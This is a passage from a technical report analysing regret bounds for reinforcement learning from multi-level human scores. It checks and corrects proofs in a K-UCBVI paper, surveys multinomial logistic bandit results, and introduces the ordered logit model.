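Elahi and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm on the 8 × 8 coin-collecting grid from the first section, with 50-step episodes. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.91 and in each of the other three with probability 0.03, so an average of 4.5 moves per episode go in an unintended direction. It cannot leave the danger cell once it has entered.

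Under the initial scoring rule, a run that ends in the danger cell gets 0, each coin raises the score by one level, and runs that collect all the coins and reach the goal get the top score. Elahi and colleagues fitted softmax weights to this rule and drew the labels for the main experiment from the fitted model, so the labels follow the softmax model by construction. The experiment uses d = 7 features and K = 4 or 6 levels.

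Instead of searching over all policies, the practical version considers only those that choose an action from the current state. It improves the policy with REINFORCE, using 50 simulated runs for each gradient estimate, until the policy stops changing. The agent then makes one run, receives a score and updates ŵ with a projected gradient step. So every label comes with a full round of policy optimisation, which costs no human effort because the known transitions make simulation possible. (Such a policy can take account of the coins already collected only if the state records them.)

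Each experiment had 6,000 episodes and 20 repetitions. Elahi and colleagues report that the agent learned an optimal policy for both values of K. They used a bonus of 10/√n instead of the one from Lemma 2, whose constants they describe as large in practice. For K = 4, this bonus is enough to raise every trajectory to the maximum score of 3 during the first 11 episodes, and it falls to 0.13 by episode 6,000.

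They also tested noisy judges, replacing a share u of the labels with a category drawn uniformly at random. This changes the expected score from R(τ) to

(1 − u)R(τ) + u(K − 1)/2.

With u = 0.1 and K = 4, this is 0.9R(τ) + 0.15. For any u below 1, the change preserves the order of runs by expected score. It also preserves the order of policies, because a policy's value is an average of these scores, so the best policy stays the best.

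Noise of this kind mainly slows learning. It shrinks the differences between runs by 10%, which alone raises the number of labels needed for the same precision by a factor of 1/0.81, or 1.23. It also adds variance, so a run that would otherwise always receive a 3 now has a label variance of 0.33. The experiments showed slower convergence with more noise, but they did not test judges whose mistakes favour some runs over others, which could change the order. Even uniform noise does not quite fit the softmax model, because it keeps every category's probability above u/K however large the logits are. The fitted scores could therefore still be ordered differently from the true ones.

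### An eigenvalue that is always zero

The checks of the proof from here on are original calculations.

The matrix Q_n is never invertible, because adding the same vector to every w_i changes no probability. λ_n is therefore zero for every dataset, and the bounds in both lemmas are infinite because they divide by λ_n. Elahi and colleagues assume that Q_n is invertible. They suggest a regularised fit for cases where it is not, but they do not prove a bound for that fit.

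The remedy, as for a fixed dataset, is to consider only weights whose K vectors sum to zero. With this restriction, w* and ŵ still have length at most B. For a vector v with blocks v_0 to v_(K−1) that sum to zero, expanding the squares gives

vᵀQ_n v = (2/K) Σ_i v_iᵀS_n v_i.

On these weights, then, λ_n is 2/K times the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix S_n. The d eigenvalues of S_n add up to the average squared length of the feature vectors, which is at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d. Therefore

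**λ_n ≤ 2/(Kd).**

The number of features does not appear in Theorem 3, but this inequality shows that λ contains it. In the best case, Lemma 1 becomes ‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ 2Kd e^(4B) h_n, and the leading term of the theorem becomes

16K²d e^(8B) C √(N log(12N/δ)/2).

The bound in Lemma 1 grows linearly with d, which is not excessive for a bound on Euclidean distance. When the features are spread evenly, the Euclidean error is √d times the error ‖D‖_S from the fixed dataset, and ‖D‖_S itself grows with √d.

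For K = 4, d = 7, B = 1, n = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, the factor 2Kd e^(4B) is 56 × 54.6 = 3,057 and h_n is 3.386 × √(4.382/12,000) = 0.0647. Lemma 1 then bounds the weight error by 198, but ŵ and w* both have length at most 1, so they are at most 2 apart. In large samples with evenly spread features, the typical error is about 0.31.

### A missing square

The proof of Lemma 1 compares the average loss ℓ at the true weights with the average loss at the fitted weights. Let Δ = ŵ − w*. Since the curvature is at least η times Q_n,

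ℓ(w*) − ℓ(ŵ) ≥ (η/2) ΔᵀQ_nΔ.

(The proof takes the gradient at ŵ to be zero, which may be false if ŵ has length exactly B. The inequality still holds, because the loss at the constrained minimum cannot initially decrease in the direction of w*.)

In the published proof, the right-hand side is η√(ΔᵀQ_nΔ), without the square that appears in the general definition of strong convexity two pages earlier. The inequality cannot hold for small errors without the square, because a smooth function rises only with the square of the distance from its minimum. For example, x² is only 0.0001 at a distance of 0.01 from its minimum.

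The next step of the proof bounds the difference in loss by 2h_n. With the square restored, this gives

**‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ 2√(h_n/(ηλ_n)).**

Because h_n shrinks like 1/√n, this bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many labels instead of four. The sum of n^(−1/4) over N episodes is at most (4/3)N^(3/4), so the first term of Theorem 3 becomes

(32/3) K e^(4B) √(C/(ηλ)) (log(12N/δ)/2)^(1/4) N^(3/4).

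The regret is still sublinear, but the average loss per episode now falls like N^(−1/4).

In the example, the corrected bound is 19.9, smaller than the published 198. The two bounds are equal when h_n = ηλ_n, where both are 2. For B = 1, the error cannot exceed 2, so the published bound is larger than the corrected one only when both are too large to be useful. With the best possible eigenvalue, the two bounds are equal at about 59 million labels. At 5.9 billion labels, the published bound is 0.2, but the argument justifies only the corrected bound of 0.63.

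### Hoeffding's inequality for chosen weights and chosen runs

The bound of 2h_n on the difference in loss comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality twice, once at w* and once, wrongly, at ŵ. With independent runs, the second application would be easy to repair. All candidate weights lie in a ball of radius B, and a standard uniform-convergence argument shows that the largest amount by which the observed loss falls below the expected loss anywhere in the ball is at most 4B√(K/n) on average. This bound does not depend on d, and in the example it is 0.10, compared with an h_n of 0.065.

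The runs are not independent, however. The proof defines the expected loss as an average over randomly sampled trajectories, but their distribution changes from episode to episode. As with binary labels, defining the expected loss as an average over the label alone, given the trajectory and everything before it, solves this problem. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which is the version of Hoeffding's inequality for martingales, then gives the same margin h_n at w*.

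This definition also helps with the fitted weights. The loss from one label is log Σ_j exp(w·φ_j) − w·φ_y. Given the trajectory, only the last term is random, and it is linear in w, so the difference between the chance errors at ŵ and w* shrinks in proportion to ŵ − w*. The published argument instead bounds this difference by 2h_n, however close ŵ and w* are. Using the linearity restores the 1/√n rate for adaptively chosen runs too, and sharper bounds for multinomial bandits use the same idea. The missing square and the misuse of Hoeffding's inequality are therefore errors in the proof of Lemma 1 that need not change its rate.

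### Good coverage conflicts with low regret

The problem with λ is harder to remove. The theorem takes the minimum of λ_n over all episodes, but S_n has rank at most n, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever n is less than d. With seven features, λ_1 to λ_6 are all zero even after the restriction to weights that sum to zero, so the bound is infinite again. Starting the minimum after some exploratory episodes would avoid this.

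Nothing in the algorithm keeps λ_n away from zero afterwards, and successful learning pushes it down. Suppose that the transitions are deterministic, that all the best runs have the same feature vector φ*, and that any other run scores at least g less on average. Take a direction of length 1 orthogonal to φ*. Only the other runs contribute to S_n in this direction, and each contributes at most 1/n. The smallest eigenvalue of S_N is therefore no larger than the share of other runs among the N episodes, so on average the regret is at least

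(K/2) λ g N.

The theorem needs λ to stay above a fixed positive number to give a regret of order √N, but if λ did so, the regret would grow linearly with N.

The two bounds can both hold only if λ shrinks as N grows. Ignoring logarithms, the leading term of the theorem has the form c√N/λ. Since this must be at least (K/2)λgN, λ is at most of order N^(−1/4), and the leading term is at least of order N^(3/4). So in problems of this kind, the theorem cannot guarantee a better rate than N^(3/4), even if Lemma 1 has the rate 1/√n.

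The eigenvalue used to get 198 is an extreme case that requires S_n to be 1/d times the identity matrix and every feature vector to have length 1. The best kind of run can then make up at most one episode in seven, and the rest must be worse.

The grid features cannot reach this eigenvalue. They are never negative, so the off-diagonal entries of S_n can be zero only if no run has two positive features. But a run that ends anywhere other than the goal or the danger cell has a positive distance to both. However, the random moves on the grid keep some variety in the runs, so λ_n need not fall to zero.

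### The same bonus for every run

Unlike the trajectory bonus of Chatterji and colleagues, b_n depends on the episode number and λ_n but not on the trajectory τ. Adding the same number to every trajectory's score does not change which policy ranks highest, so apart from the effect of the cap at K−1, the learner greedily runs the policy with the highest fitted score.

A greedy learner can get stuck on the worse method. Suppose that K = 2 and that the robot can choose between method A, with features (1, 0), and method B, with features (0, 1). A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8. The first policy picks A or B with equal probability. If it picks A, a regularised fit gives the untried method B an estimated success rate of 1/2, so the learner keeps using A as long as A's successes outnumber its failures. By a standard result on random walks, this continues forever with probability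 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With probability 0.1 overall, then, the learner never tries B and loses 0.2 in every episode, so the average regret over N episodes is at least 0.02N.

This does not contradict Theorem 3, since λ_n stays at zero if the robot never tries B, but it shows that the assumption about λ replaces exploration. If Lemma 2 holds with a λ that stays away from zero, even a learner without any bonus loses at most 2b_n in episode n, because its estimates for its own policy and for the best policy are each wrong by at most b_n. Its regret is then at most the first term of the theorem's bound, so the second term is unnecessary.

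The cap affects the choice of policy, but not in a way that encourages exploration. Suppose K = 4, so scores are capped at 3, and the bonus is 1, as in the experiments at n = 100. One policy always produces runs with a fitted score of 2. Another produces runs with a fitted score of 3 in 80% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, so its average is higher, at 2.5. After the bonus and the cap, the first policy has a value of 3 and the second only 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7. The cap makes the learner prefer safe policies because it removes any part of a score above 3.

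With the bonus from Lemma 2, the cap matters for far longer. For K = 4 and B = 1, the fitted scores always lie between about 0.93 and 2.07, so the cap sets every trajectory's optimistic score to 3 until the bonus falls below 2.07. Even with the best possible eigenvalue, that takes about 10 trillion episodes. Until then, all policies tie, and the algorithm has no rule for choosing among them.

### How the exponent grows with the number of levels

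Because each w_i is assumed to have length at most B/K, the bound on the logits shrinks as K grows if B stays fixed. For B = 1 and K = 4, no logit can exceed 0.25 in absolute value, and all expected scores lie between 1.26 and 1.74. The expected scores of the best and worst possible runs therefore differ by less than half a level.

It is fairer to compare different values of K with the logit bound s held fixed. Then B = Ks, and the factor e^(8B) becomes e^(8Ks). With s = 1, this factor is about 9 million for two levels, 8 × 10¹³ for four and 7 × 10²⁰ for six. The table-clearing robot has weights of length up to 2.25 after centring, so B must be at least 9 and the factor is at least about 2 × 10³¹.

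Labels that follow a fixed rule closely also need large weights. For a four-level score to agree with the rule 90% of the time, the logit of the right category must exceed the other three by at least 3.3 on average. Then s is at least 1.65 and B at least 6.6, which makes e^(8B) almost 10²³. Elahi and colleagues do not report the length of the weights they fitted to the grid experiment's rule. Distances on the grid can reach 14 cells, so the features must be rescaled to satisfy the assumption about their length, which makes the weights longer still.

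This growth with K is unnecessary. The proof uses B only to bound the logits. If the fit restricts each w_i to length at most s, the same argument works with s in place of B, and the factor becomes e^(8s), which is about 2,981 for s = 1, whatever the number of levels.

Half of the remaining exponent comes from Lemma 2 and is also avoidable. Its proof bounds the product of two category probabilities by e^(4B)/K², although such a product can never exceed 1/4. A direct calculation does better. The derivative of the expected score with respect to the logit of category i is p_i(i − R). These K derivatives sum to zero, and their absolute values add up to the mean distance of the label from R, which is at most (K−1)/2. As a vector, they therefore have length at most (K−1)/(2√2), so

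**|R̂(τ) − R(τ)| ≤ ((K−1)/(2√2)) ‖ŵ − w*‖.**

For K = 4 the factor is 1.06. At B = 1, Lemma 2 uses 437.

With both changes, the exponential factor in the score bound falls from e^(8Ks) to e^(4s). In the example, where s = 0.25, the bound on the weight error drops from 198 to 5.5, and the bound on the score error drops from 86,400 to 5.8, which is still larger than the range of the scores.

The next table gives the published bounds for both values of K used in the experiments, with d = 7, B = 1, 6,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and the best possible eigenvalue. The large-sample errors are for evenly spread features and nearly uniform labels.

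| Quantity | K = 4 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight error, bound in Lemma 1 | 198 | 332 |
| Weight error in large samples | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Score error, bound in Lemma 2 | 86,400 | 218,000 |
| Score error in large samples | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| Regret, bound in Theorem 3 | 3.7 billion | 9.4 billion |
| Largest regret the score range allows | 18,000 | 30,000 |

For K = 4, scores lie between 0 and 3, so regret over N episodes cannot exceed 3N. The regret bound falls below 3N only after about 7 × 10¹⁴ episodes. Even this assumes that λ_n keeps its best possible value, which would require the learner to keep making bad runs.

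The experiments use a bonus of 10/√n, which is about 670,000 times smaller than the bonus from Lemma 2 for K = 4. By the large-sample calculation, this is a sensible size. The standard error of a fitted score is about 3.0/√n for K = 4 and 4.5/√n for K = 6, so the bonus is 3.4 and 2.2 standard errors respectively. But these standard errors assume that the runs cover all feature directions equally. For a run in a direction that the learner has hardly tried, the error can be many times larger, while the bonus stays the same.

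## Multinomial logistic bandits: sharper bounds for K outcomes, and what they give for episodes

A *bandit* is reinforcement learning with a single step. In each of N rounds, the learner picks a feature vector φ from a given set, observes one of K outcomes, i, and receives its known reward r_i. In a *multinomial logistic bandit*, the outcome follows the softmax model. The usual example is an advertisement that a user can click, save for later, block or ignore. If r_i = i, the expected reward is the expected score.

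A bandit has no transitions and needs no planning, so the analysis can focus on d, K and the curvature. The resulting bounds are much sharper than the one in the K-UCBVI theorem. Most of the argument carries over to episodes because it uses only the distribution of the label given φ.

(A related problem with almost the same name has the learner offer a set of items, from which the user picks one. As with the ranked lists of Zhu and colleagues, it has one shared weight vector instead of one per outcome.)

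### A confidence set built from the gradient

The first regret bounds for this problem come from Amani and Thrampoulidis (2021), in *UCB-based Algorithms for Multinomial Logistic Regression Bandits*. Their confidence set uses the *gradient map* g_t(w), which has one block of d numbers for each category i:

λw_i + Σ_(q<t) p_i(w, φ_q) φ_q.

Apart from the penalty term λw_i, this is the total of the feature vectors that the weights w predict for category i. At the penalised maximum likelihood estimate ŵ, the block equals the observed total, the sum of φ_q over the rounds in which category i occurred. The difference g_t(w) − g_t(ŵ) therefore compares predictions with observations. The confidence set contains every w of length at most B with

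(g_t(w) − g_t(ŵ))ᵀ H_t(w)⁻¹ (g_t(w) − g_t(ŵ)) ≤ β_t²,

where H_t(w) is λI plus the covariance that the totals would have if w were the true weights.

Suppose that K = 2, that every run has the single feature φ = 1, and that 99 of 100 runs succeeded. If we ignore the penalty, a candidate w with success probability 0.95 predicts 95 successes with a standard deviation of 2.2. The observed 99 is 1.8 standard deviations away, so w stays in the set if β_t is 2. Each candidate's distance from the data is measured in its own standard deviation, so κ does not appear in β_t. An ellipsoid uses one matrix for all candidates and must allow for the smallest slope among them, which multiplies its radius by κ.

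### Where the binary proof stops

With two categories, the difference between two success probabilities equals the difference in their logits times a single number, the average slope of the logistic function between those logits. With K categories, the average slope is a matrix that differs from one trajectory to the next, and it no longer factors out of the sums over past rounds.

With more than two categories, the expected score is also no longer an increasing function of a single logit. For example, raising the logit of category 2 raises a run's expected score if that score is below 2 and lowers it if above. A learner therefore cannot be optimistic just by taking the largest plausible value of one logit, as it can in the binary case.

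Amani and Thrampoulidis bound the slope matrices from above by their largest eigenvalue L, which is at most 1/2, and from below by 1/κ. For any weights in the confidence set, the error in the expected earnings is then at most

2‖r‖Lβ_t √(κ(1+2B)) ‖φ‖,

where ‖r‖ is the length of the vector of values (3.7 for scores from 0 to 3) and ‖φ‖ is the norm from the inverse of κλI + Σφ_qφ_qᵀ. The learner uses this bound as its exploration bonus. By the elliptical potential lemma, the bonuses add up to a regret of order

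**‖r‖LKd√(κN) log N.**

They describe the linear growth with K as optimal, but κ also depends on K. They fix the weights of one category at zero, so κ is at least K², as in the analysis of fixed data. This means K√κ grows at least as fast as K².

Part of this growth comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds the length of a label's residual vector by about √K. The positive entries and the negative entries each sum to at most 1 in absolute value, so the length is at most √2. Using √2 reduces the radius from order K√d to order √(Kd). Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Online (Multinomial) Logistic Bandit*, obtain the same reduction from a refined concentration inequality.

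In the conference version of their paper, Amani and Thrampoulidis add a second algorithm. Its regret is of order K^(3/2)d√N log N, plus a term that contains κ but grows only logarithmically with N. The algorithm is computationally intractable because its confidence set is too complicated to optimise over.

### Self-concordance

The factor 1 + 2B in the error bound and the removal of κ from the leading term both depend on *self-concordance*, which limits how fast the slope can change relative to its size.

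In one dimension, the logistic function has slope P(1 − P). The derivative of this slope, P(1 − P)(1 − 2P), is never larger in absolute value than the slope itself, so moving the logit by an amount a changes the slope by a factor of at most e^a. For example, the slope is only 0.0067 at a logit of 5 and 0.0025 at 6, but the ratio is 2.7, just under e.

Self-concordance also implies that the average slope between two logits that differ by a is at least the slope at either end divided by 1 + a. Between 0 and 5, the average slope is 0.099. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the bound guarantees an average of at least 0.25/6 = 0.042, whereas the smallest slope on that interval is 0.0067. Two weight vectors of length at most B give logits that differ by at most 2B, hence the factor 1 + 2B.

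The softmax model has the same property, which follows from the variance formula in the analysis of fixed data. Suppose the logits change by u_0, …, u_(K−1). Each probability then changes by a factor of at most e^a, where a is the difference between the largest and smallest u_i. The curvature in any direction v is a variance, the minimum over c of Σp_i(v_i − c)², so it changes by at most the same factor.

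To see why κ can leave the leading term, suppose that a learner repeats one kind of run n = 10,000 times.

| Success probability | Slope | Error in the logit | Error in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.101 | 0.0010 |

The errors are standard errors. When success is nearly certain, the logit estimate is five times less accurate, but the estimated success probability is five times more accurate. This is because a small slope makes the logit harder to estimate but also reduces the effect of logit errors on the probability. A proof loses this cancellation if it uses the smallest slope to bound the logit error and the largest to convert that into a probability error. When the fitted logits are close to the true ones, self-concordance ensures that the slopes at the two are nearly equal, so a proof can use the cancellation.

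The remaining error is second-order, proportional to the square of the error in the logit. In the worst case these squares shrink like κ/n, and the sum of 1/n over N rounds is about log N. So κ moves from the term that grows with √N to one that grows with log N. For large κ, that term can still dominate for many rounds.

### The same rate at a constant cost per round

Maximum likelihood uses all the earlier labels in every round, so its computation per round grows with t. Zhang and Sugiyama replace it with *online mirror descent*, which updates the weights using only the latest label. The step size in each direction depends on the curvature accumulated there over earlier rounds. The proof has to show that these one-pass estimates are nearly as accurate as the full fit. A binary argument fails here too, because it needs the slope of the logistic function to equal the product of the distances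 from the predicted probability to the two possible labels, and no such identity holds with more than two labels.

Their confidence set is an ellipsoid whose matrix contains the slopes at the fitted weights, and its radius is of order √(Kd) up to logarithms. The bonus has a closed form, with one term for the first-order error and another for the second-order error. The regret is of order Kd√N, and κ again appears only in a term that grows like a power of log N.

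In simulations with five outcomes, two features and 3,000 rounds, their algorithm had lower regret than the first algorithm of Amani and Thrampoulidis and took 49 seconds rather than 2,460. But "constant" means only that the computation per round does not grow with the number of rounds. The projection step takes on the order of (Kd)³ operations, which is about 2 × 10¹² per label with four categories and the 4,096 features of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

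### A confidence set from an algorithm that never runs

The likelihood-ratio set of Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy for fixed data has a counterpart for bandits, which contains all weights whose total log-loss is at most β² above that of the best fit ŵ. This set is convex, so it is easier to optimise over than the set from the gradient map. Choosing β² is difficult when earlier labels influence later choices.

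Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion*, introduce a forecaster who predicts each label before seeing it. The excess loss of w* then splits into two parts:

L(w*) − L(ŵ) = [L(w*) − L(forecaster)] + [L(forecaster) − L(ŵ)].

The second bracket is the forecaster's regret in *online learning*, where the comparison is with the best fixed weights in hindsight. For two categories, a known forecaster has regret of at most 10d log(e + Bt/(2d)) on every possible sequence of labels. The first bracket cannot be large, because no forecaster can be expected to beat the true probabilities. Lee, Yun and Jun bound it with a martingale inequality and obtain

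β² = 10d log(e + Bt/(4d)) + 2(e − 2 + B) log(1/δ).

The forecaster only needs to exist. The learner never runs it, so it does not matter that the best known one is very slow. Earlier sets of this kind had a radius in which a power of B multiplied d. Here B and d are in separate terms, apart from the logarithm. For two categories, this makes the regret's leading term scale with B, compared with B^(5/2) for an earlier tractable algorithm that also used a loss-based set.

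A calculation original to this report makes the second term smaller still. The exponential of the first bracket is the probability that the forecaster gave to the observed labels, divided by their true probability. Each new factor in this ratio has expected value 1 given the past, so the ratio is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the first bracket therefore stays below log(1/δ) for all t with probability at least 1 − δ. For B = 5 and δ = 0.05, this reduces the second term from 34 to 3. The argument holds for any K, and in the resulting bound only the forecaster's regret depends on K.

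For K outcomes, Lee and colleagues report a rate of d√(κKN) for a tractable algorithm and d√(KN) for an intractable one, with additional powers of B. They list the first bound of Amani and Thrampoulidis with K^(3/4) instead of the published K. The difference comes from the penalty λ, which is of order Kd in the published rate. Putting λ of order K^(3/2)d into the same explicit formula gives K^(3/4).

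### When the curve of the softmax helps

The calculation with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 suggests that regret should be smaller when the best choice has a nearly certain outcome. For two outcomes, Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes proved this in 2021. Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026), in *Enjoying Non-Linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits*, extend it to K outcomes, with a regret bound of order

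‖r‖d√(KN/κ_*),

up to logarithms. They define κ_* as ‖r‖² divided by the variance of the earnings under the best choice. Substituting this definition gives a simpler form,

**d√(K Var_* N),**

where Var_* is that variance. For four equally likely scores from 0 to 3, Var_* is 1.25. If the best choice receives a 3 with probability 0.99 and the other scores equally often, Var_* is 0.046, and the bound on the regret is 5.2 times smaller. The simpler form also shows that adding a constant to all the values changes nothing, as should be the case. Bounds that contain ‖r‖ alone get worse.

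The algorithm first explores until its confidence set is small enough that the slopes at any two candidates in it differ by a factor of at most e. It then runs mirror descent within this set. The main difficulty in the proof is showing that the variances over all rounds add up to little more than N Var_*. This is easy with two outcomes because the slope changes no faster than the success probability, so a choice that loses little has a variance close to that of the best choice.

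With more outcomes it may not. Suppose the best choice almost always receives a 2, while another receives a 3 with probability 0.65 and a 0 otherwise. The second choice earns only 0.05 less per round on average, but its variance is 2.05 instead of nearly zero. Boudart and colleagues handle such cases with a constant ν, equal to twice the largest difference in mean squared earnings between any two choices, divided by the gap in expected earnings between the best choice and the next best. Here ν is about 74, and it multiplies a term of order κd²K² log²N, so the leading term may take many rounds to dominate.

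They also state a lower bound of order d√(K Var_* N) and call their algorithm minimax-optimal, meaning that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. But the upper bound is for a finite set of choices, while the lower bound is for the set of all feature vectors of length 1. On that set there is no gap between the best choice and the next best, so ν is infinite and the upper bound is vacuous. The lower bound also allows the values r_i to be chosen to make the problem hard, so it does not establish that the factor √K is necessary for scores from 0 to K−1.

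The published constants are so large that, for K = 4, d = 7, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the exploration phase is longer than the whole run unless N exceeds about 580 billion, even with κ at its smallest possible value of 4. A variant removes this fixed phase by exploring only when a feature vector is still too uncertain. *Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Lee and Oh, 2025) gives a related result for learners that offer sets of items. Once N is large enough, the regret of these learners is of order d log N times the square root of the summed reward variances.

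The next table gives all the rates with K as the total number of outcomes. It omits logarithms, powers of B and terms that grow more slowly than √N.

| Result | Regret, leading term | Cost of round t |
|---|---|---|
| Amani and Thrampoulidis, first algorithm | ‖r‖dK√(κN) | grows with t |
| Amani and Thrampoulidis, second algorithm | ‖r‖dK^(3/2)√N | intractable |
| Lee and colleagues, first algorithm | ‖r‖d√(κKN) | grows with t |
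| Lee and colleagues, second algorithm | ‖r‖d√(KN) | intractable |
| Zhang and Sugiyama | ‖r‖dK√N | constant |
| Boudart and colleagues, finite set of choices | d√(K Var_* N) | constant |
| Boudart and colleagues, lower bound | d√(K Var_* N) | |

For four equally likely scores, ‖r‖K is 15.0 and √(K Var_*) is 2.2, so the last algorithm improves on the one before it by a factor of 6.7 in the leading term, before constants. (Boudart and colleagues define κ for weights that sum to zero and describe it as equal to the older κ up to constant factors. At equal probabilities the two are K and K², so this is true only if K counts as a constant.)

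### A repaired bound for K-level scores after each episode

These tools are enough to repair the K-UCBVI theorem of Elahi and colleagues for known transitions. The derivation and its numbers are original calculations, not a published theorem. We assume that the true weight vectors w_0 to w_(K−1) sum to zero, each has length at most s, and their concatenation has length at most B.

**A valid confidence set.** Let m = e^(−2s)/K, the lower bound on the curvature from the fixed-data analysis. Before episode t, the learner chooses, among the weights w that satisfy the assumptions, those that minimise the total log-loss on the earlier labels plus m|w|²/2. Let M_t = I + Σ_(q<t) φ_qφ_qᵀ and let g_i be the random part of the gradient for category i.

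For any vector a of K numbers, the quantity a_y minus its mean lies in an interval of width at most √2|a|, so its exponential has an expected value of at most exp(|a|²/4). The Gaussian averaging argument for good-or-bad labels now works in (K−1)d dimensions. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, for all N episodes at once,

Σ_i g_iᵀM_t⁻¹g_i ≤ log(2/δ) + ½(K−1)dℓ, where ℓ = log(1 + N/d).

This holds even though earlier labels influence later trajectories. Let D_i be the error in the fitted w_i. The loss curves upward by at least m, and comparing gradients at the fitted and true weights gives

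√(Σ_i D_iᵀM_tD_i) ≤ β, where β = K e^(2s) √(log(2/δ) + ½(K−1)dℓ) + B.

**From weights to scores.** The expected score changes by at most (K−1)/2 times the largest change in any logit. In terms of the Euclidean length of the K logit changes, the factor is (K−1)/(2√2), as the previous section showed. For a trajectory τ, that length is at most β‖φ(τ)‖, where ‖φ‖ = √(φᵀM_t⁻¹φ). The bonus is therefore

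b_t(τ) = (K−1)β‖φ(τ)‖/(2√2).

This bonus depends on the trajectory, unlike the bonus in K-UCBVI. Poor coverage of a direction increases only the bonuses of trajectories that use that direction, so no assumption about the smallest eigenvalue is needed.

**Adding up.** The learner caps the optimistic score R̂(τ) + b_t(τ) at K−1 and runs the policy with the highest expected value of this score. Its expected loss in episode t is at most the expected value of min{2b_t(τ), K−1} under that policy. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality replaces these expected values with the values for the observed trajectories, at a cost of (K−1)√(N log(2/δ)/2). By the elliptical potential lemma, the observed ‖φ(τ_t)‖² sum to at most 2dℓ, so their square roots sum to at most √(2dℓN). With probability at least 1 − δ,

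**Regret(N) ≤ (K−1)β√(dℓN) + (K−1)√(N log(2/δ)/2).**

Since β is of order K^(3/2)e^(2s)√d, the regret is of order K^(5/2) e^(2s) d√N, up to logarithms.

For K = 4, d = 7, s = 0.25, B = 0.5, N = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, β is 57 and the new bound is about 92,000, compared with 3.7 billion for the published theorem. Both exceed the largest possible regret, 3N = 18,000. The new bound falls below 3N after about 400,000 episodes, and the published one after about 7 × 10¹⁴. But with logits this small, no two runs differ by more than 0.49 in expected score, so regret is at most 0.49N. The new bound falls below that limit only after almost 30 million episodes.

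The factor e^(2s) remains because the derivation uses the smallest curvature for every trajectory. Replacing β and b_t with the confidence set and two-part bonus of Zhang and Sugiyama can move this factor to a term that grows like a power of log N. The replacement works because their proof requires only that each label follows the softmax model given its feature vector and the past, and the same martingale step connects expected and observed bonuses. The leading term is then of order ‖r‖Kd√N. Since ‖r‖ is about K^(3/2)/√3 for scores from 0 to K−1, this is of order K^(5/2)d√N, as before but without e^(2s).

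The further improvement by Boudart and colleagues does not carry over so directly to episodes. Their proof compares every round with one best feature vector, but the best policy in an episode can produce many trajectories, only some of which have nearly certain scores.

### What unknown transitions and planning would add

If the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities, it needs the second kind of bonus from Chatterji and colleagues, multiplied by K−1 because scores can be that much larger than 1. The regret gains a term of order

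(K−1)H^(3/2)√((H+X)XA) √N,

along with terms that are smaller or do not grow with N. On the grid with 64 cells, four actions and 50 steps, its coefficient is about 180,000 for K = 4, before constants and logarithms. The corresponding coefficient for learning the scores is about 170 with s = 0.25. Better bounds for the labels would therefore hardly change the total unless the transitions are known or the bound for learning them also improves.

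Planning is a separate difficulty, even when the transitions are known. The bandit algorithms calculate an optimistic value for each choice, and the constant amount of computation stated for each round ignores the number of choices. In an episode, the choices are policies, and the grid has 4^3,200 (about 10^1,927) deterministic policies even if they depend only on the current cell and the time step.

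The dynamic programming of Chatterji and colleagues avoids listing them when the features are sums over steps, but with K categories it needs K−1 running totals of logits instead of one. If the planner rounds each total to one of 100 values, each cell and time step has 100 combinations for a good-or-bad label and a million for a four-level score. The planner must also track the totals for the bonus.

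## Using the order of the categories: fewer parameters and more information per label

The softmax model does not use the order of the labels 0 to 3. Using that order reduces the number of unknown weights and makes it possible to calculate how much more information each label provides on a longer scale. The calculations below are original unless attributed to a named paper.

### One latent score and K−1 thresholds

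The *cumulative logit model*, or ordered logit, gives each trajectory a single latent score z = w·φ(τ). The person's impression of the run is z plus random noise, and the label is the number of thresholds c_1 < … < c_(K−1) that the impression exceeds. With logistic noise,

P(y ≥ k) = μ(z − c_k) for k = 1, …, K−1,

where μ is the logistic function. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use this model to train reward models for language models.

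Suppose the thresholds are 1, 2 and 3 and a run of the table-clearing robot has latent score z = 3.2. It gets at least a 1 with probability μ(2.2) = 0.90, at least a 2 with probability 0.77 and a 3 with probability 0.55. The expected score is the sum of these probabilities, 2.22. Each probability increases with z, so runs have the same order by latent score as by expected score. An optimistic learner can therefore use an upper confidence limit on z, a shortcut that isn't available in the softmax model with more than two categories.

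The cumulative model has d + K − 1 parameters, while the softmax model has (K−1)d. For K = 5 and d = 100, these are 104 and 400. The cumulative model's features must not include a constant, because raising its weight and all the thresholds by the same amount leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. In large samples, the excess log loss of a correct model is its number of parameters divided by 2n. At n = 6,000, this is 0.009 for the cumulative model and 0.033 for the softmax model.

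The expected score benefits less from using the order of the categories. Its typical error is the same under the ordinal and softmax models when the category probabilities vary little between trajectories. If they vary strongly, the extra weights in the softmax model can make its error up to √(K−1) times as large, which is twice as large for five categories.

If the ordering assumption is false, the cumulative model can rank runs wrongly however many labels it gets. Suppose fast runs get a 0 with probability 0.4 and a 3 with probability 0.6, while slow runs get a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 2 with probability 0.9. The expected scores are 1.8 and 1.9, so slow runs are better. No single latent score can describe this pattern, because speed makes both the lowest and the highest label more likely. If half the labelled runs are fast and half are slow, the maximum likelihood fit gives the higher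 latent score to the group with the higher average label percentile. Counting half of any ties, the percentiles of the four labels are 0.10, 0.225, 0.475 and 0.85. The average is 0.55 for fast runs and 0.45 for slow ones, so the cumulative model ranks fast runs higher. A softmax model with a feature for each kind of run would learn both expected scores correctly.

### What a longer scale adds

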